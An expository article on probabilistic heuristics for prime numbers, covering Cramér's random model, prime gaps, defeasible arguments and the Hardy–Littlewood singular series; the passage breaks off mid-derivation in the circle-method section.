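# Probabilistic heuristics about prime numbers as a model for arguments open to revision

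## How can a fixed fact about numbers have a probability?

A prime number is a whole number above 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself. The sequence begins 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and never ends. Nothing in it is random, because any given number is either prime or not, and enough arithmetic will settle which. Yet number theorists routinely assign probabilities to statements about primes. They have long been unable to prove the answers to many simple questions, such as whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. A few lines of probability give a definite answer to these questions, often a numerical one. A *probabilistic heuristic* is an argument of this kind, which estimates a fixed mathematical quantity by treating parts of it as random events. Mathematicians use such arguments to decide what is worth trying to prove. As far as anyone can check, the arguments are usually right,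 but occasionally they are badly wrong.

### What "probability 1/log x" means

The starting point is the density of the primes. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and log the natural logarithm. By the prime number theorem, the ratio of π(x) to x/log x tends to 1 as x grows. Jacques Hadamard and Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved this in 1896. Carl Friedrich Gauss had noticed the pattern a century earlier, in 1792 or 1793, when he counted primes in blocks of a thousand and found that they thin out in proportion to 1/log n. *About the cover* (Tschinkel 2005) reprints the 1849 letter in which Gauss recalled this. The integral of 1/log x over a range is a very good estimate of the number of primes in it. Between 1.9 million and 2 million, the integral is 6,904.54, and there are 6,904 primes.

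Primes near x have density about 1/log x, which people often express by saying that a number near x "is prime with probability 1/log x". Near a million, log x is about 13.8, so the probability is about 7 percent. But 1,000,003 is prime and always was, so it seems odd to say that it has a 7 percent probability of being prime.

One way to make sense of the phrase is to choose the number at random. Freiberg (2026), in *Biases in the distribution of primes in short intervals*, picks an integer a uniformly at random between n and 2n. Then "a is prime" is a random event, and its probability is the proportion of primes in the range. On this reading, the 7 percent describes a stretch of numbers, not any single number in it. The proportion in a short stretch can also be far from the average. Gauss's papers contain a tally of the primes in the third million, divided into 10,000 blocks of a hundred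 numbers each. Gauss devised the scheme, and Goldschmidt, who continued the count for him, worked from published tables of factors. The average block holds 6.79 primes; by the tally, which has a few errors, 1,998 blocks held exactly seven and 25 held only one.

The phrase can also describe what somebody is entitled to believe before doing the arithmetic. A person who knows only that 1,000,003 is about a million should give it a 7 percent chance of being prime, and more computation changes that figure even though the number stays the same. Its last digit is 3, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it, which raises the figure to 18 percent. Its digits add up to 4, so 3 doesn't divide it either, which raises the figure to 27 percent. A full primality test raises it to 100 percent.

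The two readings agree for a question like this one, because 27 percent is also the frequency of primes among numbers near a million that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The degree of belief is the frequency of primes among all the numbers the reasoner cannot yet tell apart from the one in question.

Other questions have no such class to count over. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use the example of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic procedure that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. They consider whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. If every output bit behaves like a separate fair coin flip, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, and the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. There is only one SHA-256 and the question has one answer, so the 63 percent can only be a best guess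 by someone who cannot check every input. "There are infinitely many twin primes" is also a single statement, so any probability attached to it has to be a degree of belief under limited computation.

### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, or 10,007 and 10,009. To estimate how many there are up to some large N, we can pick x at random from 1 to N. By the prime number theorem, x and x + 2 are each prime with probability about 1/log N. The estimate requires the probability that both are prime, which the theorem does not give.

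The usual move is to multiply. Christiano, Neyman and Xu, who wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, call the rule behind it the *presumption of independence*: given probabilities for A and for B, and no knowledge of how A and B are related, estimate the probability of both as the product, and revise the estimate if a relation turns up later. For twin primes the product is 1/(log N)², so there should be about N/(log N)² pairs up to N. For N equal to a million that comes to roughly 5,200. (The estimate is crude. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood's correction for divisibility by small primes raises it by about 30 percent.)

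If x is chosen at random from a range, the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is the proportion of x in the range for which this is true. Multiplying the separate probabilities that x is prime and that x + 2 is prime amounts to a claim about that proportion that nobody has derived. Freiberg calls independence "the vulnerable step" for this reason. Christiano and colleagues defend assuming it anyway, on the grounds that someone who has to name a number has no reason to guess that one event makes the other more likely rather than less, so zero correlation is the natural guess. This is a decent argument for a default, but it gives no assurance that the true correlation is near zero, because there may be a relation that the person estimating hasn't noticed.

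Terence Tao set out the working rule in a 2012 blog post on the ABC conjecture (a statement about the prime factors of three numbers, two of which add up to the third). His *basic heuristic* is that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. His *advanced heuristic* is that if events have some obvious correlation but no further one is suspected, they should behave as if they were independent after conditioning on whatever causes the correlation.

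Parity shows how the conditioning works. All primes except 2 are odd, so if x is a prime other than 2, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. When x is even, x and x + 2 are never both prime. When x is odd, each is prime with probability 2/log N, and multiplying these gives 4/(log N)² among odd x. Since half of all numbers are odd, the overall probability is 2/(log N)², twice the basic estimate. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers this estimate, and the same procedure accounts for each of these primes in turn.

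Tao acknowledged that the rule is vague, because it depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as an obvious reason. In *Is it plausible?* (2012), Barry Mazur, a number theorist at Harvard, reduces the method to the assumption that one knows every relevant systematic constraint and that "the rest is random". He calls this a somewhat hubristic way to reason, though a common and often powerful one.

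Probabilistic arguments are common in number theory. Christiano and colleagues sampled from the 105 pages that Wikipedia lists under unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a probabilistic argument they would consider convincing for more than three quarters of them. They caution against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard for such arguments they could not guard against their own bias or tell how often an equally convincing argument could be found for something false.

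### Chance and defeat

An estimate made this way can miss for two quite different reasons, and the probabilities in the calculation cover only one of them.

The basic heuristic gives each number x from 10,000 to 10,100 a probability of about 1/85 of starting a twin prime pair, so the stretch should contain one pair or slightly more. It actually contains four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If pairs fell independently at the predicted rate, about 3 percent of such stretches would contain four or more, or about 7 percent after the 30 percent correction. That is unusual, but not enough to cast doubt on the heuristic. The same sort of scatter left 25 of the blocks in Goldschmidt's count with a single prime. A random model predicts scatter as well as an average, so it can quantify this first kind of uncertainty, *chance*.

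The basic heuristic applies unchanged to pairs of *neighbouring* primes, n and n + 1. Each number is prime with probability about 1/log n, so both are prime with probability about 1/(log n)², which gives about 5,200 expected pairs up to a million. If we write p(n) for 1/(log n)² and treat different pairs as independent, which uses the presumption a second time, the chance of finding no pair between A and B is the product of the factors 1 − p(n) over that range. This product is at most e raised to the power of minus the sum of the p(n). The sum grows without limit as B increases, so the chance of finding no pair shrinks to zero, wherever A is. The heuristic therefore gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs.

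2 and 3 are the only neighbouring numbers that are both prime, because one of any two neighbours is even and the only even prime is 2. Granville and Lumley (2020), in *Primes in short intervals*, describe the failure to account for this as the "obvious flaw" in the random model of the primes that Harald Cramér built on Gauss's density.

A fact like "one of the two is even" is a *defeater*. Once somebody notices it, they have to give up the conclusion, even though each step was reasonable given what they knew before. Arguments that can be defeated this way are called *defeasible*. Some defeaters have a much smaller effect. For example, x and x + 2 are either both even or both odd, but accounting for this only changes the estimate by a constant factor, and the argument still predicts infinitely many pairs.

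The uncomfortable part is that the calculation for neighbouring primes came out at probability 1. One might have hoped that an argument with a hidden hole in it would at least return a hesitant number. The reason it doesn't is visible if one writes out in full the probability that a reasonable person should give to "there are infinitely many pairs". It is

P(infinitely many, if no relation was missed) × P(no relation was missed) + P(infinitely many, if one was missed) × P(one was missed).

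The random model supplies the first of these four quantities and has no bearing on the other three. The first quantity is 1 for both neighbouring primes and twin primes, so it can't explain why the twin prime conjecture is more believable than the false claim that there are infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes. For neighbouring primes, the model leaves out a relation, and given that relation the probability of infinitely many pairs is 0. The twin prime conjecture is more believable because people have looked hard for a relation between x and x + 2 that would stop the pairs, and have found only ones that change the constant.

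Considering larger numbers does not help either. It makes the model's prediction more certain, because the expected count rises and the relative scatter falls. Up to a million, the independent model already puts the chance of at most one neighbouring pair below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. That figure is correct for the model, but it does not measure the risk that the model has left something out. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in such an argument quantify the uncertainty from chance and none of the uncertainty from defeasibility.

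### How this differs from a proof and from a table of cases

A proof that there are infinitely many twin primes would have to rule out every pattern in the primes that could make the pairs run out, including patterns nobody has thought of. The heuristic argument only has to account for the structure noticed so far, which is why it fits into a paragraph and a proof is still missing. One valid proof is also enough to settle the question, but if Alice has found a heuristic reason to expect more pairs and Bob a reason to expect fewer, a sensible estimate has to use both. How a formal procedure might do that is an open problem. Still, the heuristic is much closer to a proof than to a hunch. Every step in the twin prime estimate except the multiplication is ordinary deduction, so a critic knows exactly which step to challenge.

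A probabilistic heuristic also differs from extrapolation, where one checks many cases and infers that the pattern will probably continue. Mazur calls the first "reasoning from randomness" and the second "reasoning from consequence", and applies both to the conjecture, presented by Leonhard Euler in 1775, that every number from 11 onwards that leaves remainder 3 on division by 8 is a square plus twice a prime. In extrapolation, each successful case, such as 11 = 1 + 2·5, 19 = 9 + 2·5 or 27 = 1 + 2·13, adds a little confidence. The heuristic argument uses counts instead. Ignoring constant factors, there are about √X squares and X/log X doubled primes below X, so there are about X^(3/2)/log X ways to add one to the other, far more than the X numbers the sums could equal. As far as anyone knows, squares and doubled primes are unrelated except through their remainders on division by 8. The sums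 should therefore cover a fixed positive share of all whole numbers, which is a weaker claim than Euler's but of the same general kind.

Unlike the table, the count gives a reason for the pattern, and that reason leads to new conjectures. Mazur observes that the same reasoning works just as well if the squares are replaced by the values of any other fixed polynomial with positive whole-number coefficients, a claim that no list of sums starting with 11 would have suggested. Tables alone can also mislead. Mazur notes that specialists still believe some conjectures in number theory even though a huge amount of data, read naively, would point to a different answer.

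The same distinction matters for theories of *logical uncertainty*, which concern what a reasoner should believe about mathematics before it has a proof. *ARC paper* (Jenner, 2022), a short summary of the work by Christiano and colleagues, quotes their comparison with existing approaches such as logical induction. Those approaches mostly formalise learning from cases, in which a reasoner gets good at predicting whether a statement holds for n after seeing whether it holds for 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n − 1. Such a reasoner could come to trust the multiplication rule after watching it succeed many times, but it would not recognise the twin prime argument as a good one on first seeing it.

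For neighbouring primes, though, a table is a much better guide than the heuristic. Anyone who lists the primes up to 100 will find only one pair, 2 and 3, where the heuristic predicts a steady supply, and will look for the reason. Checking cases is the easiest way to catch a missed relation, provided that the relation shows up among numbers small enough to check.

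## What does Cramér's random model of the primes predict?

The calculation for neighbouring primes treated every number as a separate random draw. Harald Cramér, a Swedish mathematician who also worked in statistics, made a general method of this in a paper of 1936. Kourbatov (2014), in *The Distribution of Maximal Prime Gaps in Cramér's Probabilistic Model of Primes*, reprints the passage that sets it up. There is one urn for every whole number, holding black and white balls, and for n above 2 the chance of drawing a white ball from urn n is 1/log n. Somebody draws one ball from each urn. The numbers whose urns gave a white ball form a random set, and they stand in for the primes. (The rule can't start at 2, because 1/log 2 is about 1.44. Kourbatov makes 2 a "prime" with certainty and leaves 1 out.)

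The model includes 3 in the set with probability 1/log 3 ≈ 0.91, independently of every other number. It does not use divisibility, so its predictions follow only from the density of the primes and the presumption of independence.

Cramér's rule for using the model is to prove that the random set has some property with probability 1, or *almost surely*, and then to conjecture that the primes have it too. He added that "we cannot in general conclude" anything about the primes this way. The random set almost surely has some properties that the primes lack. For example, it almost surely differs from the set of primes, because the chance that infinitely many draws all match a list written down beforehand is zero. A less contrived example is that it almost surely contains infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers, while the only such pair among the primes is 2 and 3. Applying the rule therefore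 takes judgement about which properties to carry over. In his 2006 survey *Small gaps between prime numbers*, Soundararajan recommends "a liberal dose of salt", though he also calls the model very effective at predicting answers.

### The Borel–Cantelli lemma

The urns give a probability for each separate event, such as a long gap starting at one particular number, but Cramér's rule is about the whole infinite set. The usual way to get from the separate probabilities to a statement about the whole set is the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which concerns the sum of the probabilities of an infinite sequence of events.

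If the sum is finite, then almost surely only finitely many of the events happen. The probabilities from the Nth event onwards add up to the expected number of those events that happen, and this total shrinks to zero as N grows. The chance that at least one of them happens can't be larger than the expected number, so it also shrinks to zero.

If the sum of the probabilities is infinite and the events are independent, then almost surely infinitely many of them happen. As with neighbouring primes, this is because the chance that nothing happens from the Nth event onwards is a product that shrinks to zero. For example, a lottery ticket that wins on day n with probability 1/n, independently of other days, will almost surely keep winning for ever, at longer and longer intervals. If the daily probability is 1/n² instead, the ticket will almost surely win only finitely many times.

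### How many primes there are up to x

The expected number of "primes" up to x in the model is the sum of 1/log n, which is very close to the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. Because the draws are independent, their variances add, giving a total of about x/log x, so the count typically differs from its expected value by about √(x/log x). When x is a million, this typical error is 269. There are actually 78,498 primes up to a million and the integral is about 78,627, so the real error is roughly half the model's typical error. At 10¹⁸ the integral is too high by about 22 million, and the model's typical error is 155 million.

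Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, turn this into an almost sure statement with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent draws differs from its mean. For any small ε > 0, the probability of an error larger than x^(1/2+ε) is at most 2·exp(−2x^(2ε)). The sum of these probabilities over all whole numbers x is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the error almost surely exceeds x^(1/2+ε) for only finitely many x. Cramér had a sharper version, in which the largest errors are of size √(2x·log log x/log x).

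For the actual primes, the claim that the error stays below x^(1/2+ε) for every ε > 0 and all large x is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven. The random set obeys its version of the hypothesis because independent draws produce errors of about square-root size. The model explains why the hypothesis is the natural guess for the primes, but that guess depends on the primes behaving like a typical random set in this respect.

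### How many primes there are in a short stretch

Next, take an interval near x of length c·log x, where c is fixed. It contains c·log x numbers, each "prime" with probability 1/log x, so on average it contains c "primes". To find the chance of exactly k, note that there are about (c·log x)^k/k! ways to choose their positions. The chosen numbers are all "prime" with probability (1/log x)^k, and the rest all fail to be with probability close to e^(−c). When these three are multiplied, the logarithms cancel and leave

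c^k·e^(−c)/k!

Cramér's model predicts that the number of primes in an interval of length c log x near a large number x approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean c. For an interval of length log x, this gives a 37 percent chance of no primes, a 37 percent chance of one, an 18 percent chance of two and an 8 percent chance of three or more.

Soundararajan derives the matching rule for gaps. The gap after a large prime p should exceed t·log p with probability about e^(−t). The average gap near p is log p, so about 5 percent of gaps should be more than three times the average and about 10 percent should be less than a tenth of it. For the actual primes, this means that the share of primes up to x followed by such a gap should tend to the given figure as x grows.

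Goldschmidt's tally of the third million allows a rough test. Independent draws with the same average would put exactly seven "primes" in about 1,540 of his 10,000 blocks and exactly one in about 64 blocks. The tally has 1,998 and 25. The real primes are more evenly spread than the model's, at least at this size, and a few errors in the tally can't explain the difference. The prediction concerns the limit of large x, so the tally doesn't refute it. But independence is clearly not quite right in the third million, and the most likely reason is divisibility. Only about 27 numbers in each hundred have no factor of 2, 3 or 5, and for the same average, the count of primes varies less when they are drawn from a few likely candidates than from many unlikely ones.

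### The largest gap

The chance that k numbers in a row after n contain no "prime" is (1 − 1/log n)^k, or about e^(−k/log n). Such a run could start at roughly x places up to x, so the expected number of runs is about x·e^(−k/log x). This falls below 1 when k passes (log x)², so the model predicts that the largest gap is about that size. For x equal to a million, the prediction is about 191. Among the real primes, the largest gap below a million is 114, after 492,113.

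The Borel–Cantelli lemma makes the argument precise. The chance that n is "prime" and that the next "prime" is more than (1 + ε)(log n)² away is about 1/(n^(1+ε)·log n). For positive ε, the sum of these chances over all n is finite, so almost surely only finitely many gaps are that long. For negative ε, the sum is infinite. Overlapping runs are not independent, but the sum stays infinite when restricted to runs that don't overlap, so almost surely infinitely many gaps are that long. The ratio of a gap to (log p)², where p is the "prime" before it, therefore comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often and exceeds any fixed number above 1 only finitely often. Cramér proved this for his random set.

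The model also has properties that Cramér did not state. Banks and colleagues point out that the largest gap up to x, divided by (log x)², almost surely tends to 1, so the largest gap is close to (log x)² at every large x, not just at occasional ones. Kourbatov worked out that the random variation in the largest gap follows the Gumbel distribution, which hydrologists and actuaries use for extreme events, and is only about as large as one average gap.

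For values of x within reach of computation, (log x)² is a rather crude estimate of the largest prime gap up to x. It comes from counting every number as a possible start of a gap, although gaps start only at primes, and there are only about x/log x of those. Replacing x with x/log x in the calculation gives log x·(log x − log log x), a formula that J. H. Cadwell proposed in 1971. The correction becomes negligible relative to (log x)² as x grows, but very slowly.

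### Slightly longer intervals

Gaps of about (log x)² mean that some intervals of that length contain no primes. The model predicts that slightly longer intervals all contain close to the expected number. If the length is (log x)^λ for some fixed λ above 2, the expected number of "primes" is μ = (log x)^(λ−1). For a small fraction δ, the chance that the count differs from μ by more than δμ is about e^(−δ²μ/2).

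There are about x = e^(log x) intervals to consider up to x. If λ is greater than 2, μ grows like a power of log x greater than 1, so δ²μ/2 eventually exceeds log x for any fixed δ > 0. The probabilities of a deviation larger than δμ then have a finite sum over all starting points. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely, the number of "primes" in every interval of this length beyond some point is within a fraction δ of the expected number. If λ is exactly 2, both exponents are proportional to log x and the argument fails, as it must, because there are gaps of about that length.

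The prediction may apply only to very large numbers. With λ = 3 and an allowed error of 10 percent, the two exponents balance when log x is 200, where x has 87 digits. An interval there is 8 million long and should contain 40,000 primes. Tables of primes stop far short of this range, so checking cases was unlikely to expose a mistake in the prediction. A theorem Helmut Maier proved in 1985 showed that the prediction is false for the primes.

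### The gap prediction and the data

The prediction about the largest gap has held up much better, in that nobody has found evidence against it. Kourbatov reports a computation by Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi covering every prime up to 4×10¹⁸. Apart from the gaps after 2, 3 and 7, every gap after a prime p in that range is shorter than (log p)².

The closest approach is a gap of 1,132 that Bertil Nyman found after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. There (log p)² is about 1,230, so the ratio is 0.9206. Cadwell's formula gives about 1,105 at the same point. According to the encyclopedia article *Prime gap*, newer searches had found longer gaps but no higher ratio as of May 2026. The largest known maximal gap (one longer than all the gaps before it) was then 1,854, found by Robert Smith.

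Some searches target gaps that are long relative to the average gap between primes of that size. Nicely (2017), in *New prime gap of maximum known merit*, announced a gap of 8,350 after an 87-digit prime. It came from Gapcoin, a relative of Bitcoin whose computers search for prime gaps. The gap is 41.9 times the average for its size, the highest such multiple known, but only about 0.21 times (log p)². If the model is right, some gaps between 87-digit primes are nearly five times as long, but nobody can search all of those primes.

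All this agrees with a largest gap of about (log x)², but it is weak evidence for the exact constant. Up to 10¹⁸ the largest gap is 1,442, while (log x)² is 1,718 and Cadwell's formula gives about 1,563. Banks and colleagues think the computations strongly support Cadwell's formula, although its estimate here is 8 percent too high. The ratio of 0.92 comes from the most extreme case in the whole range. The tables are just as compatible with a limiting constant somewhat above or below 1.

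### What is proved about large gaps

The proven upper and lower bounds on prime gaps are both far from the prediction. The best upper bound comes from Roger Baker, Glyn Harman and János Pintz, who proved in 2001 that the gaps near x are at most about x^0.525 once x is large enough. They did not work out how large x must be. *Weakening the Legendre Conjecture* (2026) still gives this as the strongest result of its kind, and adds that an explicit threshold for x would take enormous effort to find and would probably be extremely large.

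Even assuming the Riemann hypothesis, the known bounds on prime gaps are far larger than (log p)². Cramér showed that the hypothesis limits gaps to a constant times √x·log x. In 2019 Carneiro, Milinovich and Soundararajan proved, also under the hypothesis, that the gap after every prime p ≥ 3 is below 0.88·√p·log p. At Nyman's prime this allows a gap of about 1.3 billion, while the actual gap is 1,132. Visser (2026), in *Primes in short intervals assuming the Riemann hypothesis*, calculates that the conditional bound becomes smaller than x^0.525 only beyond 3.5×10⁹⁰. The hypothesis also falls slightly short of proving the old conjecture that there is always a prime between two consecutive squares, although that conjecture permits gaps vastly longer than (log p)².

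The opposite task is to prove that some gaps are long for the size of the numbers around them. The numbers from m! + 2 to m! + m are all composite, since m! + j is divisible by j. But when m! is about x, m is only about log x/log log x, so this gap is shorter than average. Replacing m! with the product of the primes up to m gives a gap of only about average length.

Better constructions choose a remainder for each prime up to some limit y so that every number from 1 to H has the chosen remainder for at least one of the primes. The Chinese remainder theorem then gives an N of at most about e^y for which N + 1 to N + H are each divisible by one of these primes. The difficulty is to make H large compared with y. Robert Rankin's 1938 construction uses most of the primes to cover nearly all the numbers and reserves one for each number left over. For more than seventy years, improvements changed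 only the constant in his bound, and Paul Erdős offered $10,000 for a proof that the constant could be arbitrarily large. In 2014 James Maynard, and independently Kevin Ford, Ben Green, Sergei Konyagin and Terence Tao, found ways to make one reserved prime cover many leftover numbers. The five then together proved a bound that grows faster than Rankin's.

Two manuscripts from 2026 go further, though Freiberg (2026), in *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve*, marks both as unrefereed. One credits the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the leftover composite numbers easier to cover in groups. The other, OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes*, credits GPT-6 Astra. Its proof shifts N by multiples of the product of the small primes until larger primes divide all the leftover numbers. OpenAI also supplies a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

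The table gives each bound as a multiple of the average gap, log X. Here log₂ X means log log X, and log₃ and log₄ continue the pattern. The last column evaluates the multiple for million-digit numbers without the constant factors, so it gives only a rough scale.

| Lower bound for the largest gap up to X | Multiple of the average gap | At a million digits |
|---|---|---|
| Rankin, 1938 | log₂ X · log₄ X / (log₃ X)² | 2 |
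| Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao, 2018 | log₂ X · log₄ X / log₃ X | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 (unrefereed) | log₂ X / log₄ X | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 (unrefereed) | (log₂ X)² · log₄ X / (log₃ X)² | 29 |
| Cramér's model (prediction) | log X | 2,300,000 |

So the theorems allow the largest gap to be far smaller or far larger than (log x)². The belief that it is about that size comes from heuristic arguments and tables.

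### Cramér's conjecture and the constant 1

People use the name "Cramér's conjecture" for claims of different strength. Cramér proved that the limiting ratio is 1 for his random set, but wrote only that one may take this "as a suggestion" that "some similar relation may hold" for the primes (quoted by Banks and colleagues). The usual modern form, which Freiberg gives, is that the gap after a prime p is at most some constant times (log p)². Kourbatov uses the name for the stronger claim that the largest ratios of the gap to (log p)² approach exactly 1, and in 2014 he thought it likely to be true. In 1964, Daniel Shanks made the still stronger conjecture that the largest gap up to x, divided by (log x)², tends to 1.

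The bound of order (log p)² depends much less on the model's accuracy than the constant of 1 does. Suppose the model leaves out some structure in the primes, and the chance of a run of k non-primes near x is really e^(−ak/log x) for some fixed number a. Repeating the calculation gives a largest gap of about (log x)²/a, which has the same order of magnitude for every a but a constant of 1 only if a is exactly 1. A constant of exactly 1 therefore requires independence to be accurate for the rarest and longest runs. Soundararajan thought that constant unlikely and expected one of at least 1.12.

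## How did Hardy and Littlewood correct the assumption of independence?

The main omission in Cramér's model is divisibility by small primes. For a fixed pattern such as n and n + 2, calculating its effect requires only fractions. Hardy and Littlewood (1922; the journal volume is dated 1923) published the correction in *Some Problems of 'Partitio Numerorum'; III*, more than a decade before Cramér described his urns. They derived it through difficult analysis, but an argument about remainders, which Soundararajan sets out, gives the same numbers and is an easier place to start.

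### Twin primes, one prime at a time

For n and n + 2 both to be prime, neither can be divisible by any prime p other than itself. A random number is not divisible by p with probability 1 − 1/p, so the probability that neither of two independent random numbers is divisible by p is (1 − 1/p)². But n and n + 2 are not independent, and p divides one of them exactly when n leaves remainder 0 or p − 2 on division by p. If p is odd, these are two different remainders out of p, so the probability that p divides neither number is 1 − 2/p. If p is 2, they are the same remainder, and the probability is 1/2.

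The estimate N/(log N)² treats n and n + 2 as independent. The correction for each prime p is therefore the true probability that p divides neither number, divided by the probability if the two were independent.

| Prime p | n and n + 2 both escape | Two unrelated numbers both escape | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.4063 |
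| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.3672 |
| 11 | 9/11 | 100/121 | 99/100 | 1.3535 |
| 13 | 11/13 | 144/169 | 143/144 | 1.3441 |

For odd p the ratio simplifies to 1 − 1/(p − 1)², which is slightly below 1. The running product therefore falls with every further prime, but more and more slowly. It is about 1.323 after all the primes below 100. Its limit is 1.3203236, as Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, notes, where Cramér's model has 1. (The name *twin prime constant* usually means half of this number, 0.6602, which is the product without the factor for 2.)

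The ratios are exact for any fixed list of primes. For 2, 3 and 5, eight of the 30 possible remainders on division by 30 share no factor with 30, so the probability that two independently chosen numbers are both divisible by none of these primes is 64/900, or 7.11 percent. For n and n + 2 both to be divisible by none of them, n must leave remainder 11, 17 or 29, which has probability 10 percent. Dividing 10 by 7.11 gives 1.406, the third entry in the last column.

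With the full correction, the estimate for twin primes up to N becomes 1.3203·N/(log N)². For N equal to a million, this raises the estimate from about 5,200 to about 6,900. That is still too low, because the formula applies the density of primes near a million to the whole range, and primes are slightly more common among smaller numbers. Replacing N/(log N)² with the integral of 1/(log t)² corrects this and gives about 8,250, which is within about 1 percent of the true count. Hardy and Littlewood insisted on the integral. The Norwegian mathematician Viggo Brun had tried to estimate the constant from the tables with the cruder formula, and his value was seriously wrong.

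### Other differences

Pairs of primes that differ by 6, such as 5 and 11 or 7 and 13, should be about twice as common as twins. The numbers n and n + 6 leave the same remainder on division by 3, so they both escape 3 with probability 2/3, compared with 4/9 for unrelated numbers. The ratio at 3 is therefore 3/2 instead of 3/4. All the other ratios are the same as for twins, so the constant doubles to 2.6406. (Other primes may lie between the two. The count includes 5 and 11 although 7 is also prime.)

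The ratio rises in the same way at any odd prime p that divides the difference, by a factor of (p − 1)/(p − 2). Pairs that differ by 4 should be as common as twins, because no odd prime divides 4. A difference of 30 gains a factor of 2 from the prime 3 and 4/3 from the prime 5, so it should occur 8/3 times as often as a difference of 2. If the difference is odd, one of the two numbers is always even, so the ratio at 2 is zero.

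The correction averages exactly 1 over all differences, because it is 0 for odd differences and averages 2 for even ones. Among even differences, a fraction 1/p are divisible by the odd prime p and gain the factor (p − 1)/(p − 2), so the average factor for p is (p − 1)²/(p(p − 2)). This is the reciprocal of the ratio for p in the table, so the two cancel for every odd prime, leaving only the factor of 2 from the prime 2. Cramér's model is therefore right about the average, although it is wrong about nearly every individual difference.

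### The prime tuple conjecture

The calculation works for a *prime tuple* of any length. Take k fixed shifts h₁, …, h_k and ask how often n + h₁, …, n + h_k are all prime. For each prime p, let ν(p) be the number of different remainders that the shifts leave on division by p. The numbers all escape p with probability 1 − ν(p)/p, while k unrelated numbers would do so with probability (1 − 1/p)^k. The correction, written 𝔖, is the product over all primes of

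(1 − ν(p)/p) / (1 − 1/p)^k

and its name is the *singular series*. The prime tuple conjecture is that the number of n up to x for which all k numbers are prime, divided by 𝔖·x/(log x)^k, tends to 1 as x grows, provided that 𝔖 is not zero.

The shifts 0 and 1 leave both possible remainders on division by 2, so ν(2) = 2 and the factor at 2 is 1 − 2/2 = 0. The correction thus includes the defeater for neighbouring primes automatically. The pattern n, n + 2, n + 4 has a nonzero factor at 2, but its shifts leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 on division by 3. One of the three numbers is therefore always a multiple of 3, and the only example with all three prime is 3, 5, 7. The shifts 0, 2 and 6 leave only the remainders 0 and 2 on division by 3, and the pattern n, n + 2, n + 6 has no zero factor at any prime. Its constant is about 2.858.

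A pattern of k shifts is *admissible* if, for every prime, the shifts miss at least one remainder. Only primes up to k need checking, because k shifts cannot fill all the remainders of a larger prime. Soundararajan points out that any k primes larger than k form an admissible set of shifts, because none of them leaves remainder 0 when divided by a prime up to k.

For large p the factor differs from 1 by only about k(k − 1)/(2p²). These differences have a finite sum, so the product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, which is not true of infinite products in general. The conjecture therefore predicts that a pattern occurs infinitely often, at a definite rate, unless a single small prime blocks it.

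Some of the predicted rates would be hard to guess. One example comes from comparing the patterns n, n + 2, n + 6, n + 8 and n, n + 4, n + 6, n + 10. The shifts 0, 2, 6, 8 leave four different remainders on division by 5, while 0, 4, 6, 10 leave three. For every other prime, the two sets leave the same number of remainders. The chance that none of the four numbers is divisible by 5 is 1/5 for the first pattern and 2/5 for the second, so the second should be twice as common among the primes.

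The averaging argument also extends to longer patterns. Patrick Gallagher showed in 1976 that 𝔖 averages 1 over all sets of k shifts within a long range. If the prime tuple conjecture holds with enough uniformity for patterns that lengthen along with log x, it implies the Poisson distribution that Cramér's model predicts for intervals of length c·log x. The model's errors for individual patterns cancel when one counts all of them together. (The memoir also contains what people call the second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, about how crowded primes can get, and this conflicts with the first.)

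### The circle method

Hardy and Littlewood arrived at the constant through the *circle method*, which Hardy had begun to develop with Srinivasa Ramanujan, rather than through the product over primes. The method turns counting into averaging over angles. A simplified version works as follows.

Each prime p up to N has an arrow of length log p pointing in the direction p·θ, where θ is an angle measured in full turns. Multiplying the arrow for q by the mirror image of the arrow for p gives an arrow of length log p·log q in the direction (q − p)·θ. Adding these products over all pairs of primes gives the squared length of the sum of the original arrows. If each product is turned back by 2θ and averaged over all angles, the result is zero unless q − p is exactly 2. Averaging the turned-back total therefore counts twin primes, each pair with weight log p·log q.

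The sum of the arrows is large at some angles and small at others. At θ = 0 they all point the same way, and by the prime number theorem the total is about N. At half a turn, every odd prime's arrow points backwards, so the total is about −N. At a third of a turn, primes with remainder 1 on division by 3 point to 120 degrees and those with remainder 2 point to 240 degrees. Both kinds are equally common in the long run, so the total is about −N/2. At a quarter of a turn, primes with remainder 1 on division by 4 point in the opposite direction to those with remainder 3, and the two groups nearly cancel. In general, the sum peaks near each fraction a/q of a turn, unless q is divisible by a square greater than 1. The height of the peak is N divided by the number of remainders on division by q that share no factor with q.

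Adding up the squared peaks, with the turn for the difference 2 included, gives N times a sum with one term for each denominator:

1 + 1 − 1/4 − 1/16 − 1/4 − 1/36 − …

The terms shown belong to the denominators 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. This sum is the original singular series, which is why the product still has that name. The term for denominator 6 is the term for 2 multiplied by the term for 3, and other composite denominators behave in the same way. The whole series therefore factorises as

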